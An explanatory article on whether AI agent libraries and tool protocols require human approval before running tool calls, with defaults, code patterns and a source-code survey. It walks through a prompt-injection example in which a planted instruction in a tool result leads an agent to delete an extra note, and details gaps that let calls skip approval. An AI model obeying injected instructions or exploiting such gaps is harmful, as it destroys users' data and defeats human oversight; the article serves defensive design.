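# Human approval defaults in AI agent frameworks, SDKs and tool protocols

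## How a tool call becomes an action, and who could stop it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools. With the right tools it can send an email, search a database, run a command on a computer or delete a record. The model itself produces only text, so other software has to turn that text into an action. Many developers take that software ready-made: they import an agent library, such as LangChain or the OpenAI Agents SDK, which runs the exchange between the model and its tools for them. (Vendors also use the words "framework" and "SDK", short for software development kit.)

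Some of these actions are hard to undo, and a model can get them wrong. It may misread the request, or follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or document the agent reads (prompt injection). One safeguard is an approval step, where the action waits until a person allows or refuses it. Developers can add approval steps in several places, but they don't have to. The approval default is what happens to an action when the developer hasn't configured approval.

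### The agent loop

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agent software with an assistant small enough to follow by hand. The assistant has two tools. The `list_notes` tool returns the titles of the user's notes, and `delete_note` removes the note with a given title. The user asks the assistant to list the notes and delete the one titled "old draft".

Along with this request the model receives a description of each tool: its name, what it does and what arguments it takes. The model can then return a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in the arguments, here `delete_note` with the title "old draft". Nothing has happened to the note at that moment. The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers who build on the company's Claude models. Code outside the model runs the function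 and sends the result back. Here is that code in outline, with the three places where a person could get a say:

```
# THE LIBRARY: the agent loop
run_agent(request):
    history = [request]
    repeat:
        reply = model(history, tool_descriptions)
        add reply to history
        if reply contains no tool calls:
            return reply.text
        for each call in reply.tool_calls:
            function = tools[call.name]
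            # POINT 1: the library could ask before it runs the function
            result = function(call.arguments)
            add result to history

# THE APPLICATION: the function behind the tool
delete_note(title):
    # POINT 2: the application could ask before it passes the call on
    return notes_server.delete_note(title)

# THE TOOL SERVER: the program that holds the notes
on delete_note(title):
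    # POINT 3: the server could ask before it acts
    remove the note from storage
    return "deleted"
```

On the first pass, the model returns a call to `list_notes`. The library looks up the function, runs it and adds the titles to the history. On the second pass, the model uses those titles to return `delete_note("old draft")`, and the library runs that too. On the third pass, the model returns no tool calls, so the loop ends and the user reads a message saying the note is gone. If nobody has added a check at any of the three marked points, the user first learns of the deletion from that message.

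In their attack tests, Yao and colleagues had `list_notes` return the titles followed by a planted instruction to also delete a second note, "tax records 2025". If the model follows the instruction, the loop receives another `delete_note` call with that title. The code above has no way to distinguish the deletion the user wanted from the one the attacker wanted.

A developer can also write the loop by hand. OpenAI's guide to doing this, *Function calling*, tells developers that when the model calls a function "you must execute it and return the result". The line that runs `delete_note` is then in the developer's own code, and the assistant can't delete notes without it. With a library, execution is built in, and someone has to add a pause if they want one. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes how the company's Agents SDK handles tool calls as "execute them and continue". Anthropic's *How the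 agent loop works* says that tool calls and results in the company's own library go back and forth "without yielding control back to your code".

### Who sets each point

At point 1, the library has the function's name and arguments but has not run anything yet. In the approval step described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the library records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and gives the application the pending call and the saved state of the run. The application approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from where it stopped. The developer can store the state, so the decision may come much later.

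The application controls point 2. A developer who wrote the `delete_note` function can make it ask the user a question first. But some libraries connect to a tool server directly and forward the calls themselves, so the developer has no such function to edit and must rely on whatever the library offers at point 1.

Point 3, the tool server, is the last place where the call can be stopped before the note disappears. A tool server is a separate program, often by a different author, and many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. An MCP server usually has no window of its own on the user's screen, but it can send a question back through the application, which MCP calls elicitation, or use its own channel, such as an approval web page. It cannot detect whether the user has already been asked at an earlier point. Yao and colleagues count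 only two places where a person can intervene, the server and the "host", MCP's word for the application that runs the model, because a library sits inside the host. This section treats the library and the application separately because different people write them.

The library author decides whether point 1 exists and what it does by default. The application developer can change that setting, can add a check at point 2, and must build the dialog that displays any approval question. OpenAI divides responsibility the same way for its Agents SDK. The developer's server owns the "approval decisions", while the SDK runs the loop and invokes the tools. The tool server author controls point 3. The user answers any questions that appear, and in some applications can stop them by choosing "always allow".

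The model provider, the company that trains and serves the model, influences which calls the model returns through training, but it controls none of the three points when the tools run on the developer's side. Some tools, commonly web search, run on the provider's machines instead, and Anthropic notes that such a call has usually finished by the time the application learns of it. Approval settings in a library do not reach these calls, as *Tool Approvals* notes for Vercel's AI SDK library. The roles can also overlap, since OpenAI and Anthropic each provide models and publish an agent library.

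### Four states of an approval setting

To say that a library "supports human approval" settles very little, because a vendor could truthfully say it of three quite different arrangements.

The strictest arrangement requires approval unless the developer switches it off. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, which packages the loop of the company's coding agent Claude Code, works this way. A call that needs approval goes to `canUseTool`, a callback function that the developer supplies and that can ask the user. According to the documentation, ["no callback means deny"] in the default mode, so if a developer adds a `delete_note` tool and writes nothing more, the agent cannot delete notes. The developer can lift the requirement for one tool by listing it as allowed, or for nearly everything with a mode called `bypassPermissions`. Even in the default mode, Anthropic exempts some calls, such as file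 reads inside the working directory and read-only shell commands. An approval default therefore applies to a kind of call, and two tools in one agent can have different defaults.

A framework can also offer approval but leave it off by default. In the AI SDK, tools "run automatically when the model calls them" until the developer adds an entry such as `delete_note: 'user-approval'` to the `toolApproval` setting. The OpenAI Agents SDK has a similar setting, `needsApproval`, for each tool. LangChain ships its approval step as an add-on that, according to its documentation, interrupts only calls that match a list the developer writes. A developer who lists `delete_note` and later creates a tool that empties the whole notebook has to remember to add it to the list.

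*strands.vended_interventions.hitl.hitl*, a reference page for Strands Agents, another open-source library, states that all tools require approval by default. The word "default" can mislead here, because it describes an approval handler that has no effect until the developer adds it to the agent.

Other libraries have no approval setting but let developers supply a hook, a function that the library calls at a fixed moment. CrewAI's *Tool Call Hooks* describes a hook that runs before each tool call and can block it. This hook can also ask a person at the terminal for approval, but the developer must write the question, interpret the answer and decide which tools require approval. An assistant that runs on a website needs another way to ask the person.

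Finally, a library may have neither an approval option nor a hook. Yao and colleagues found four such libraries among the sixteen they read. A developer who uses one can still request approval inside the tool's own function, at point 2, or choose a tool server that requests it.

If the developer wrote no approval code, the note is sent in all of the last three states. The states differ in how much work it would have taken to prevent that.

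### When nobody can answer

An approval step needs a rule for what happens when a request for approval cannot reach a person. The agent may be running overnight with nobody at the screen, the application may be unable to relay a tool server's request, or the code that requests approval may crash. A component fails open if it then proceeds with the action, and fails closed if it refuses. Security engineers use these terms more broadly. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, applies "failing open" to any product that responds to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options.

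Suppose the developer of the notes assistant writes a check that messages the user on Slack and waits for approval, but the connection to Slack breaks. In CrewAI, the check would be a hook. According to CrewAI's *Execution hooks*, the library ignores any error from a hook except one special type that developers raise to stop a call on purpose. The deletion would therefore go through without approval. In Strands Agents, the broken connection would abort the run, and an empty answer, such as a dialog the user closed, would count as a refusal.

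CrewAI's reason is that one faulty hook should not crash a whole run. That makes sense for a hook that only collects statistics, but much less for one whose only job is to stop deletions, and the library applies the same rule to both. Failing closed has a drawback too, because an agent that halts over a lost connection doesn't finish its work. For cybersecurity tasks, though, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

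A library's approval default does not determine whether it fails open. Strands Agents, for example, does not use its approval handler unless the developer adds it, but once added, the handler fails closed.

### Logs, allowlists and sandboxes

Documentation often lists three other controls beside approval steps, but none of them requires anyone's approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) counts something as an approval step only if the tool does not execute until the user responds. The open-source chat application ChatMCP meets this test because it shows a dialog that the user cannot dismiss without choosing, and it sends the call only if the user approves. Another chat application, NextChat, logs the call and forwards it immediately. The log may later help someone work out what the call did, but it gives no one a chance to stop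 it.

An allowlist names in advance the tools an agent may use, regardless of what a particular call would do. An assistant that is to delete old drafts needs `delete_note` on its list, and the list then allows every deletion, including the one the attacker planted. The setting's name is also confusing because it has two meanings. In OpenAI's interface for tool calling, `allowed_tools` restricts the model to the listed tools. In Anthropic's library, `allowed_tools` lets the listed tools run without approval, while unlisted tools stay available but still need it. A developer who copies the list from OpenAI's interface to Anthropic's library may believe they have restricted the agent to those tools, when they have removed the approval step for them.

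A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files, networks or accounts a program can reach. It can block actions that a check on tool calls misses. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against writing to a certain folder. The library can apply the rule to the agent's own file tools, but a script that the agent runs can open files in that folder directly, and stopping the script requires enforcement by the operating system. Anthropic therefore advises developers to use the mode that skips approval only in containers and other isolated environments. This works where nothing inside the environment is worth protecting. But the notes assistant needs access to the user's real notes to be useful, and a sandbox that allows this access also lets it delete them.

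### Why a default matters more in a library

When a single product runs tool calls without asking, its users can at least notice, look for a setting and complain to the company that made it. A library's default is harder to see and can affect many products, because it applies in every product built on the library whose developer neither changed it nor added a check elsewhere. Users of those products generally don't know which library is inside, and they can't change its default unless the developer built a setting for it. The developer can change it, but the notes at risk belong to the user, and the developer may never have considered the matter because the line that runs the function is in code they imported rather than wrote.

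## What agent libraries do when the developer sets nothing

Ten widely used agent libraries run a tool call as soon as the model makes it, unless the developer has set them up to do otherwise. Vercel's AI SDK documentation states this most plainly: "tools with an execute function run automatically when the model calls them". The `execute` function is the code that carries out the tool's action, such as deleting a note from storage. An agent given that tool can, by default, delete notes without approval.

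The table lists what a developer would use in each library to add an approval step, and what happens if they don't use it. The option names come from the vendors' documentation as of early December 2026. The last column gives the commit, which identifies the exact snapshot of the project's source code in which Yao and colleagues checked the default for tools from MCP servers.

| Library | Approval option | Default | Commit |
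|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware`, with tools listed in `interrupt_on` | Not attached; calls run | `52a4535f` (MCP adapters) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `needsApproval` on each tool | Off; calls run | `cd26bbbc` |
| Vercel AI SDK | `toolApproval` on the agent | `'not-applicable'`; calls run | `48ab95d6` |
| Google ADK | `require_confirmation` on each tool | Off; calls run | `ba456715` |
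| Microsoft Agent Framework | `approval_mode` (Python) or `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction` (.NET) on each tool | No approval; calls run | `fc3c3c07` |
| Pydantic AI | `requires_approval` on each tool | `False`; calls run | `63727505` |
| CrewAI | No dedicated option; a general hook before each call | No hook; calls run | `699cedcd` |
| LlamaIndex | No dedicated option; the developer writes the question into the tool | No question; calls run | `619d7466` |
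| AutoGen | No dedicated option | Calls run | `d07c667a` |
| smolagents | No dedicated option | Calls run | `96f33faa` |

### What the source code shows

Vendors often explain how to turn approval on without stating the default, so Yao and colleagues checked the source code. They surveyed 41 open-source hosts that support MCP, favouring the most-starred projects of each type. Of these, 25 are finished applications and 16 are agent libraries. The 16 libraries are the ten in the table plus Agno, DSPy, fast-agent, Mastra, mcp-use and Semantic Kernel.

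The study examined each library in its minimal documented use, roughly the program a newcomer would copy from the manual. An AI coding agent traced a tool call through every host's code, from the model's reply to the message sent to the tool server, looking for a place where the call has to wait for a person. It read each host at a pinned commit, so anyone can check a result against the same version of the files. A second agent, from a different vendor, independently traced 20 of the 41 hosts and reached the same outcome each time.

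By default, none of the 16 libraries had an approval step, and neither did 16 of the 25 applications. Seven libraries have an approval option that stays off until the developer turns it on: Agno, Google ADK, Mastra, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Pydantic AI and the Vercel AI SDK. Five more, including LangChain, have a general hook that runs before each call. The other four have neither.

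MCP lets a server attach annotations to a tool, including one that marks it as destructive. A library could use that annotation to decide when to ask for human approval, but none of the 16 libraries did so by default.

Agreement on all 20 hosts is a good result for a survey that AI agents carried out, but if the hosts were a random draw, a true disagreement rate of about 14 percent would still produce no disagreements one time in twenty. Two language models could also misread the same code in the same way. Running the software is a better check, and Yao and colleagues did that for four of the libraries: the OpenAI Agents SDK (version 0.24.0), LangChain's MCP adapters (0.3.2), mcp-use (1.7.1) and fast-agent (0.10.48). They connected each one to a small tool server of their own, left the approval settings alone and asked the agent to delete the note titled "old draft". When the server offered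 only the warning label, all four deleted the note without asking anyone, as expected from reading the source code.

The survey covers default code paths, so it doesn't estimate how many deployed agents act without approval. If a shop builds a support agent on the OpenAI Agents SDK and requires approval for every refund, the survey still counts the SDK as a library that runs calls without approval. Finding out how often developers add such requirements would mean examining finished products.

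The 16 out of 16 result does not mean that every library behaves this way. Yao and colleagues picked popular open-source projects by hand and did not include Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, which has a stricter default. They also traced only tools that come from MCP servers, and the table has no other evidence for AutoGen and smolagents. Vendors' documentation fills much of this gap for functions that developers write themselves.

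### Settings that start switched off

Pydantic AI, a Python library, has the simplest arrangement. A developer turns a function into a tool by putting a line above it, called a decorator, and the decorator accepts an argument named `requires_approval`. In its reference documentation, Pydantic gives the default as `False`. In the notes assistant, the tool that deletes at once and the tool that waits for a person would differ by that one argument:

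```
# Runs as soon as the model calls it
@agent.tool_plain
def delete_note(title: str) -> str:
    ...

# Waits for a person
@agent.tool_plain(requires_approval=True)
def delete_note(title: str) -> str:
    ...
```

This works for functions that the developer writes, but a tool from an MCP server has no decorator in the developer's code, so there is nowhere to put the argument. For those tools, Pydantic's *Deferred Tools* directs developers to a separate wrapper, `ApprovalRequiredToolset`. Developers who mark every risky function in their own program and then connect an MCP server need to know that the marks don't cover the server's tools.

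Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a similar option. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* tells developers to set `require_confirmation` to `True` on a tool that needs a yes or no from the user, and its example is a tool that pays out reimbursements. Google's *Tool*, in the reference for the Kotlin edition, gives the default as `requireConfirmation: Boolean = false`.

The confirmation options in Google ADK depend on the programming language. In Python and Go, the developer can set the option to true or supply a function that decides based on the tool's arguments, for example to ask only about reimbursements above 1,000. Java has only the true-or-false option, so a developer who wants a threshold has to write it inside the tool. TypeScript has no such option, so the developer has to write all of the confirmation logic in the tool's `execute` function. Google lists the feature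 for version 1.14.0 of the Python library, 0.2.0 of the TypeScript library and 0.3.0 of the Go library, and still labels it experimental.

In Microsoft Agent Framework, function calls are "resolved automatically" by default, according to Dev Leader's *Tool Approval and Human-in-the-Loop in Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), a walkthrough on a programming blog. Python developers can require approval for a tool by setting its `approval_mode` to `"always_require"`. In C# and other .NET languages, developers wrap the function in `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction`, and a function without the wrapper has no approval step.

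Microsoft's own advice conflicts with this default. Its tutorial *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* ends with a complete Python program in which one tool, which returns made-up weather, is set to `"never_require"`. In a comment above the tool, Microsoft explains that this setting keeps the sample short and that developers should use `"always_require"` in production. Taken literally, the comment would have people approving weather lookups, so Microsoft probably means it as a general caution. But developers who copy the shorter snippet earlier in the tutorial, where the weather tool has no approval setting, will not see the caution unless they read to the end.

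OpenAI's guide to approvals in its Agents SDK sets `needsApproval: true` on a tool that cancels a customer's order. OpenAI recommends such a pause before side effects "like cancellations, edits, shell commands, or sensitive MCP actions". The recommendation is for the developer to carry out, tool by tool. A second tool in the same program that edits an order would need its own `needsApproval`, because the option is off by default, as Yao and colleagues report. They found the same for local MCP servers, meaning servers that the developer's own program connects to. (Remote servers that OpenAI's API contacts on the developer's behalf are a separate matter.)

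OpenAI also warns that agents built with its Agents SDK don't automatically inherit Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent, Codex. It tells developers to add review and enforcement to their own software. Developers therefore can't infer much from Codex about what an Agents SDK program will do before it runs a command.

Agno's *User Confirmation* describes another such option, `requires_confirmation=True`, which the developer again sets on each tool. The names are easy to confuse, since `requires_approval`, `needsApproval`, `require_confirmation` and `requires_confirmation` do nearly the same job in four libraries. In the AI SDK, `needsApproval` is only for `WorkflowAgent` agents, and developers of ordinary agents are supposed to use `toolApproval`.

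### Cases that a policy leaves out

A library's default can still apply when a developer has written an approval policy, because the policy may not cover every call. In the AI SDK, for example, the `toolApproval` setting accepts a list of tools, or a function that examines each call and returns one of four results. `'user-approval'` makes the call wait for a person, and `'denied'` refuses it. `'approved'` lets the call run and records an automatic approval, while `'not-applicable'`, the documented default, lets it run with no record of approval.

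A function may also return nothing (`undefined` in JavaScript), which the AI SDK treats as `'not-applicable'`. In Vercel's example, the function for a payment tool denies the payment if the person using the agent is not an administrator. If an administrator's payment exceeds 1,000, the function asks for approval. For smaller payments by an administrator, it returns `undefined` and the payment goes through.

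In that example the last rule is deliberate. The trouble is that a forgotten case looks exactly the same to the library. Here is a policy that a developer of the notes assistant might write:

```
toolApproval: ({ toolCall }) => {
    if (toolCall.toolName === 'delete_note') {
        return 'user-approval';
    }
    // No rule for any other tool, so any other tool runs
}
```

If the developer later adds a tool called `empty_notebook`, the function returns nothing for it, and the agent can empty the notebook without approval. With no more code, the function could instead let only `list_notes` run freely and return `'user-approval'` for everything else, so a new tool would need approval until the developer exempted it. The library permits both policies. Vercel's sample of a single policy for all tools is permissive. It has rules for `deleteFile` and for calls the library flags as dynamic,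 and returns `undefined` for the rest.

The AI SDK does not support `toolApproval` for tools that belong to a subagent, a smaller agent that handles part of a task for the main one. If a developer moves the notes assistant's `delete_note` tool into a subagent, the rule above no longer applies to it, and approval has to come from another mechanism.

### Libraries in which the developer adds the approval step

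LangChain's approval add-on is middleware, a component that sits inside the agent loop and can intervene in it. The middleware requires a list, `interrupt_on`, where the developer can enter `True` next to a tool's name to make its calls pause or `False` to let them through. From version 1.3.3, the developer can also attach a condition based on a call's arguments, so that a tool pauses for only some calls.

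Developers already had to add the approval step themselves before the middleware existed. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, an early guide whose examples run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model, starts from the observation that developers don't trust a model to run certain tools on its own. It then builds a program with two tools, one that counts recent emails and one that sends an email. In the first version, the program passes the model's tool calls straight to the code that runs them. In the second version the developer puts a function called `humanApproval` in between:

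```
model -> read the tool calls -> run them
model -> read the tool calls -> humanApproval -> run them
```

The developer writes all of `humanApproval`. It prints the pending calls in the terminal and asks whether the user approves. Any answer other than "yes" or "y" stops the program with an error. The function is crude in that it asks for approval to count emails as well as to send them. But it errs on the side of caution, and it would also ask about any tool added later.

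LangChain's current middleware does most of the work that the guide left to the developer. The developer now names the tools that need approval but no longer writes the approval question, and the run can pause and resume, whereas the old program could only continue or crash. The default has not changed, and the middleware covers fewer tools than the older method unless the developer lists them all.

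CrewAI leaves more to the developer, as it has no approval setting and no list of tools to consult. It recommends its hook for safety checks, logging, monitoring and changing a tool's inputs. For approval gates, its documentation suggests `request_human_input`, a function available inside the hook.

LlamaIndex runs a tool as soon as the model calls it, and the request for human approval goes inside the tool, so the call has already started when the person is asked. LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop* demonstrates this with a function called `dangerous_task`, which first sends the question "Are you sure you want to proceed?" and waits for a reply. If the reply is "yes", the function continues. With any other reply, it reports that it has aborted the task.

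Putting the confirmation inside the tool's function gives the developer full control over the question and places the check beside the risky code, where someone editing the tool later is likely to see it. To do this for a ready-made tool from an MCP server, though, the developer has to wrap the tool in a function and give the agent that function instead. The same applies to ADK in TypeScript, where confirmation also belongs in the tool's `execute` function.

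The survey by Yao and colleagues covers three Microsoft libraries, Agent Framework, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. Only Agent Framework has a dedicated approval option. Semantic Kernel developers may be used to a filter that runs around each function call, and Dev Leader presents Agent Framework's approval setting on individual tools as a leaner replacement. A team that moves an agent between these two libraries has to rebuild its approval step. If the team forgets, the tools will still work, so the omission is easy to miss in testing.

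### Libraries and tools that ask by default

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK is the clearest exception to the pattern, because it holds a call to a developer's function by default, while Pydantic AI runs it. Neither library has a way to distinguish a harmless function from a dangerous one, since a function such as `delete_note` is given to it only as a name, a description and some code to run. That limitation alone therefore doesn't explain the usual default. Library authors have to choose between asking for approval too often and asking too rarely, and most have chosen to ask too rarely.

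A library that supplies its own tools can set an approval default for each one. The AI SDK documentation mentions `createChatTools`, a ready-made set of tools from Chat SDK for agents that work on chat platforms. In this set, the tools that write something require approval by default, as does `getUser`. A developer can override these defaults with a `toolApproval` rule. They apply only to tools in the set, so if the developer adds their own `delete_note` tool, it follows the AI SDK's usual default and runs without approval.

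Strands Agents belongs with the majority until the developer adds its approval handler, `HumanInTheLoop`. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* shows the minimum that a developer has to write:

```
agent = Agent(
    tools=[delete_files],
    interventions=[HumanInTheLoop()],
)
```

With no settings, the Strands handler requires approval for every tool. To exempt one, the developer adds it to `allowed_tools`, which is empty by default. LangChain's list instead names the tools that need approval, and the rest run without it. Either can be set up so that `list_notes` runs freely and `delete_note` waits for a person. But if someone later adds `empty_notebook` without changing the approval settings, the new tool waits for approval under the Strands handler and runs without it under LangChain's list.

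Strands Agents also lets developers give up this advantage. An entry of `"*"` in `allowed_tools` exempts every tool from approval, and an exclamation mark before a tool's name removes that tool from the exemption. For example, `["*", "!delete_note"]` lets every tool except `delete_note` run without approval. This is convenient for an agent with dozens of harmless tools, but it would also let `empty_notebook` run without approval.

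## What a developer must build to make a library ask first

The simplest approval step in Python is the built-in function `input`, which prints a question in the terminal and pauses the program until someone types a reply. That works for a script that one person runs locally. An agent behind a website can't wait this way, because the server may restart, the user's connection may close, and the approver may not see the question until the next day.

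LangChain's approval step uses a function called `interrupt`. The company says in its announcement, *interrupt*, that Python's `input` inspired the function. Unlike a program waiting on `input`, a run that stops at an `interrupt` can resume months later or on a different machine, and most of what a developer has to build follows from that difference.

### How LangChain pauses a run

Consider an email agent with three tools: `read_email`, `send_email` and `delete_email`. The developer wants a person to approve outgoing email, so they add LangChain's human-in-the-loop middleware. Its `interrupt_on` setting is a map from tool names to rules:

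```
agent = create_agent(
    model=MODEL,
    tools=[read_email, send_email, delete_email],
    middleware=[
        HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(interrupt_on={"send_email": True}),
    ],
    checkpointer=InMemorySaver(),
)
```

In place of `True`, the developer can give a set of options: which answers the reviewer may choose from, what text to show them, and a condition that decides which calls pause. When the user asks the agent to write to a supplier, the run goes as follows:

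1. The model replies with a call to `send_email`. No tool has run yet.
2. The middleware goes through the tool calls in the reply and looks up each tool's name in the map.
3. It finds `send_email` there, so it puts the tool's name, the arguments and the permitted answers into a request and calls `interrupt`.
4. LangGraph, the lower-level library on which LangChain's agents run, saves the state of the run and returns the request to the developer's program. The component that does the saving is the checkpointer.
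5. The developer's program shows the request to a person and collects a decision.
6. The program calls the agent again with a resume command that contains the decision. LangGraph loads the saved state, and the run continues.

The developer has to choose where the checkpointer keeps its data. `InMemorySaver` holds the state in the program's memory, so a restart would lose the waiting email. LangChain suggests it for testing and prototypes, and for production suggests a checkpointer backed by a database such as Postgres or MongoDB.

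The developer also needs a thread ID, which identifies each conversation so that LangGraph can find its saved run. The program has to store this ID with the question and send it back with the answer. LangChain explains that if the program sends a different ID, LangGraph starts a new thread with an empty state. That thread doesn't contain the email awaiting approval, so the answer can't release it.

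When a paused run resumes, LangGraph restarts the whole step from the beginning, so any code before the `interrupt` runs again. If a developer's own `send_email` tool saves a draft, calls `interrupt` to ask for approval and then sends, the user ends up with two drafts. A catch-all error handler around `interrupt` can cause a worse problem. The function pauses the run by raising an exception, and the handler would catch that exception, so the run would never pause. If the next line sends the email, it goes out without approval.

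Approval conditions need similar care. LangChain's sample condition for a file-writing tool requires approval only when the path does not start with `/workspace/`. The path `/workspace/../secrets.txt` starts with that prefix but leads out of the folder, so the agent could write there without approval unless the tool itself rejects such paths.

The middleware also evaluates the condition again when the run resumes. Suppose the condition pauses email only outside office hours. The agent tries to send a message at 8 p.m., and the reviewer rejects it at 9 a.m. the next day. By then the condition no longer applies, so the middleware ignores the rejection and sends the email. LangChain tells developers that a condition must always give the same result for the same call. A condition meets this requirement if it depends only on the call's arguments.

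### What the reviewer can answer

With `True` in the map, the reviewer can approve the call as it stands, edit it, reject it, or respond in place of the tool. The developer can narrow these options for each tool, for example to let the reviewer approve or reject a database command but not edit it.

After a reviewer edits a tool call, the middleware notes in the tool's result that a person replaced the call, so that the model does not issue the original again. LangChain still advises reviewers to keep edits small, because a large change may lead the model to reassess its approach and run the tool several times.

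After a rejection, the run continues without the call, and the model receives a message. If the reviewer gives no reason, the default message says that the tool did not run and that the model should not retry the call unless the user asks. For tools with side effects, LangChain recommends a more specific message that makes clear whether the model should abandon the action, ask a follow-up question or try a safer alternative.

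The fourth option, `respond`, is for tools whose purpose is to ask the user something. If a reviewer uses it to write "No, don't send this", the email isn't sent, but the middleware passes those words to the model as the result of a successful tool call. LangChain warns against using `respond` for refusals. A developer can leave it off the list of allowed options for `send_email`, but setting the tool to `True` includes it.

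### When the model sends and deletes in one turn

Suppose the user asks the agent to forward an invoice to Ana and delete the original message. The model returns two calls in the same reply, `send_email` and `delete_email`, but the map contains only `send_email`.

LangChain's class reference, *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, states that a tool without an entry in the map is "auto-approved by default". Supermodel Tools, a service that documents codebases, reproduces the February 2026 version of the source code on its page *after_model()*. In that version, the middleware looks up each tool's name and adds the call to the approval request only if it finds an entry. It leaves every other call unchanged. In one of LangChain's own tests, which Supermodel Tools also reproduces, the model calls one listed and one unlisted tool. The simulated reviewer gives a single approval, and both calls remain in the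 list to run.

The interrupt mode, which the developer sets on the middleware, then determines what happens to the invoice. In batched mode, the default, the middleware raises one interrupt for the whole reply. In per-call mode, available since LangChain 1.4.6, each listed call raises its own interrupt as it starts, and unlisted calls run right away.

| | Batched mode | Per-call mode |
|---|---|---|
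| Before the person answers | Neither call has run | The original is deleted |
| Calls in the approval request | Only the email to Ana | Only the email to Ana |
| The person approves | Email sent, original deleted | Email sent, original already deleted |
| The person rejects | Email not sent, original deleted | Email not sent, original already deleted |
| Nobody answers | Neither call runs | Email not sent, original already deleted |

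The damage occurs when the reviewer notices that the model chose the wrong Ana and rejects the email. The reviewer reasonably expects nothing to change, but the agent still deletes the invoice, and the approval request never mentioned a deletion.

Batched mode delays the deletion only as a side effect of how LangChain built it. When LangChain added support for several calls at once, its developers noted in the commit message that no tool could run until a person had answered every pending question. They considered this acceptable because the model has to wait for all the results anyway, although a slow tool that needs no approval would start late. LangChain now recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. After that, unlisted calls will no longer wait in agents that rely on the default.

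If the developer also lists `delete_email`, the reviewer can decide on both calls, and in Python rejecting one does not cancel the other. In *HITL*, a post on LangChain's forum, elozano98 reported that rejecting one action in a batch rejected all of them in the JavaScript version. Another user confirmed this and proposed a change to match Python. The JavaScript behaviour would have saved the invoice, but it is inconvenient when the calls are unrelated.

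The two modes carry different risks when several calls are waiting. Batched mode matches decisions to calls by position, so if two emails await approval and the developer's screen shows them in reverse order, a "yes" for one can send the other. Per-call mode avoids this by attaching each answer to an interrupt ID. It also checks that an answer has the right form before saving it and prevents an edit from switching to a different tool, which a batched edit can do. But if the program sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools may run while their questions still appear to be pending. A reviewer who answers again would send the same email twice, so LangChain advises checking the answers first or sending them one at a time.

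### Tools that are missing from the map

If the developer later adds a fourth tool, `forward_email`, but doesn't give it an entry in the map, the agent can forward any message to anyone without approval. The approval step still works for `send_email`, which makes the gap easy to overlook.

Renaming a tool has the same effect. If the developer changes `send_email` to `send_message` and forgets to update the map, the old entry no longer matches anything and the renamed tool runs without approval. A misspelled tool name in the map would cause the same problem from the start. A test that checks only whether the agent can send email would pass in all of these cases, because the email does go out. The developer needs a test that fails if the agent sends email without pausing for approval.

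A developer can close the gap by generating the map from the agent's list of tools, with exceptions for the harmless ones:

```
no_approval_needed = {"read_email"}

interrupt_on = {
    tool.name: True
    for tool in tools
    if tool.name not in no_approval_needed
}
```

With this code, `forward_email` needs approval as soon as the developer adds it to the list, and so does a renamed tool. This resembles the Strands Agents handler, where the developer lists the exemptions. The extra work is small, but the developer has to think of doing it.

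For tools from MCP servers, LangChain 1.4.0 and later can also carry over the server's annotations, including `destructive_hint`. A developer can use these to build the map, but every field is optional, as LangChain points out. If the map includes only tools labelled destructive, a deletion tool without a label will run without approval. Requiring approval for every tool except those labelled read-only is safer, though the developer is still trusting the server's labels.

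### How the OpenAI and Vercel libraries pause

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer sets `needsApproval` on the tool itself, so the setting still applies if the tool is renamed. When a call needs approval, the run ends with a list of pending interruptions. The program approves or rejects each one, then runs the agent again with the saved state instead of a new user message.

That state serves the same purpose as LangChain's checkpointer, but the developer's own code has to save and load it. OpenAI's list of interruptions also includes calls made by an agent that the main agent uses as a tool, which Vercel's `toolApproval` does not cover.

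Only one of the AI SDK's four approval statuses, `'user-approval'`, involves a person, and it requires two calls to the agent. The first returns an approval request instead of running the tool. The program then adds the person's decision to the conversation and calls the agent again, which either runs the tool or passes the refusal to the model. Vercel suggests that developers also instruct the model not to retry refused tool calls, which LangChain's default rejection message already does. None of the statuses affects a tool that the model provider runs on its own machines.

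In the AI SDK's usual chat setup, the server stores nothing between requests and rebuilds the conversation, including any approvals, from what the browser sends. The AI SDK documentation warns that someone who controls the browser could therefore forge an approval. The server still checks the tool's input and reapplies the rule, so a forged approval cannot override a `'denied'`. To stop other forgeries, the developer can supply a secret key that the server uses to sign each approval request. The server then refuses any approval without a valid signature.

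This protection is off until the developer supplies the key, and its name still begins with `experimental_`. The signature covers the tool's name, the call's ID and its arguments, so nobody can forge a call or alter one after the approval request is sent. It doesn't verify who approved the call. If a manager is supposed to approve refunds, the developer still has to prevent the customer's browser from submitting that approval.

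### What remains for the developer to supply

With any of these libraries, the developer still has to provide a screen that shows the question, store the paused run, find someone to answer, and decide what happens if nobody does.

The vendors' sample programs make the approval screen look easier to build than it is, because several of them never ask a person to decide. OpenAI's sample prints "Approval required" with the tool's name and approves the call on the next line. One of Vercel's approves a file deletion and records that the user confirmed it, although the program never asks the user. LangChain's resumes with `approve`. These samples are meant to show the commands, but a developer who copies one gets an agent that pauses and then approves everything.

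Vercel has another sample that the developer can adapt, a chat page with Approve and Deny buttons. Strands Agents makes asking easiest for programs that run in a terminal. If the developer adds `ask="stdio"`, the handler prints the question and reads the reply. For a website or Slack, the developer has to write a function that delivers the question and pass it to Strands Agents.

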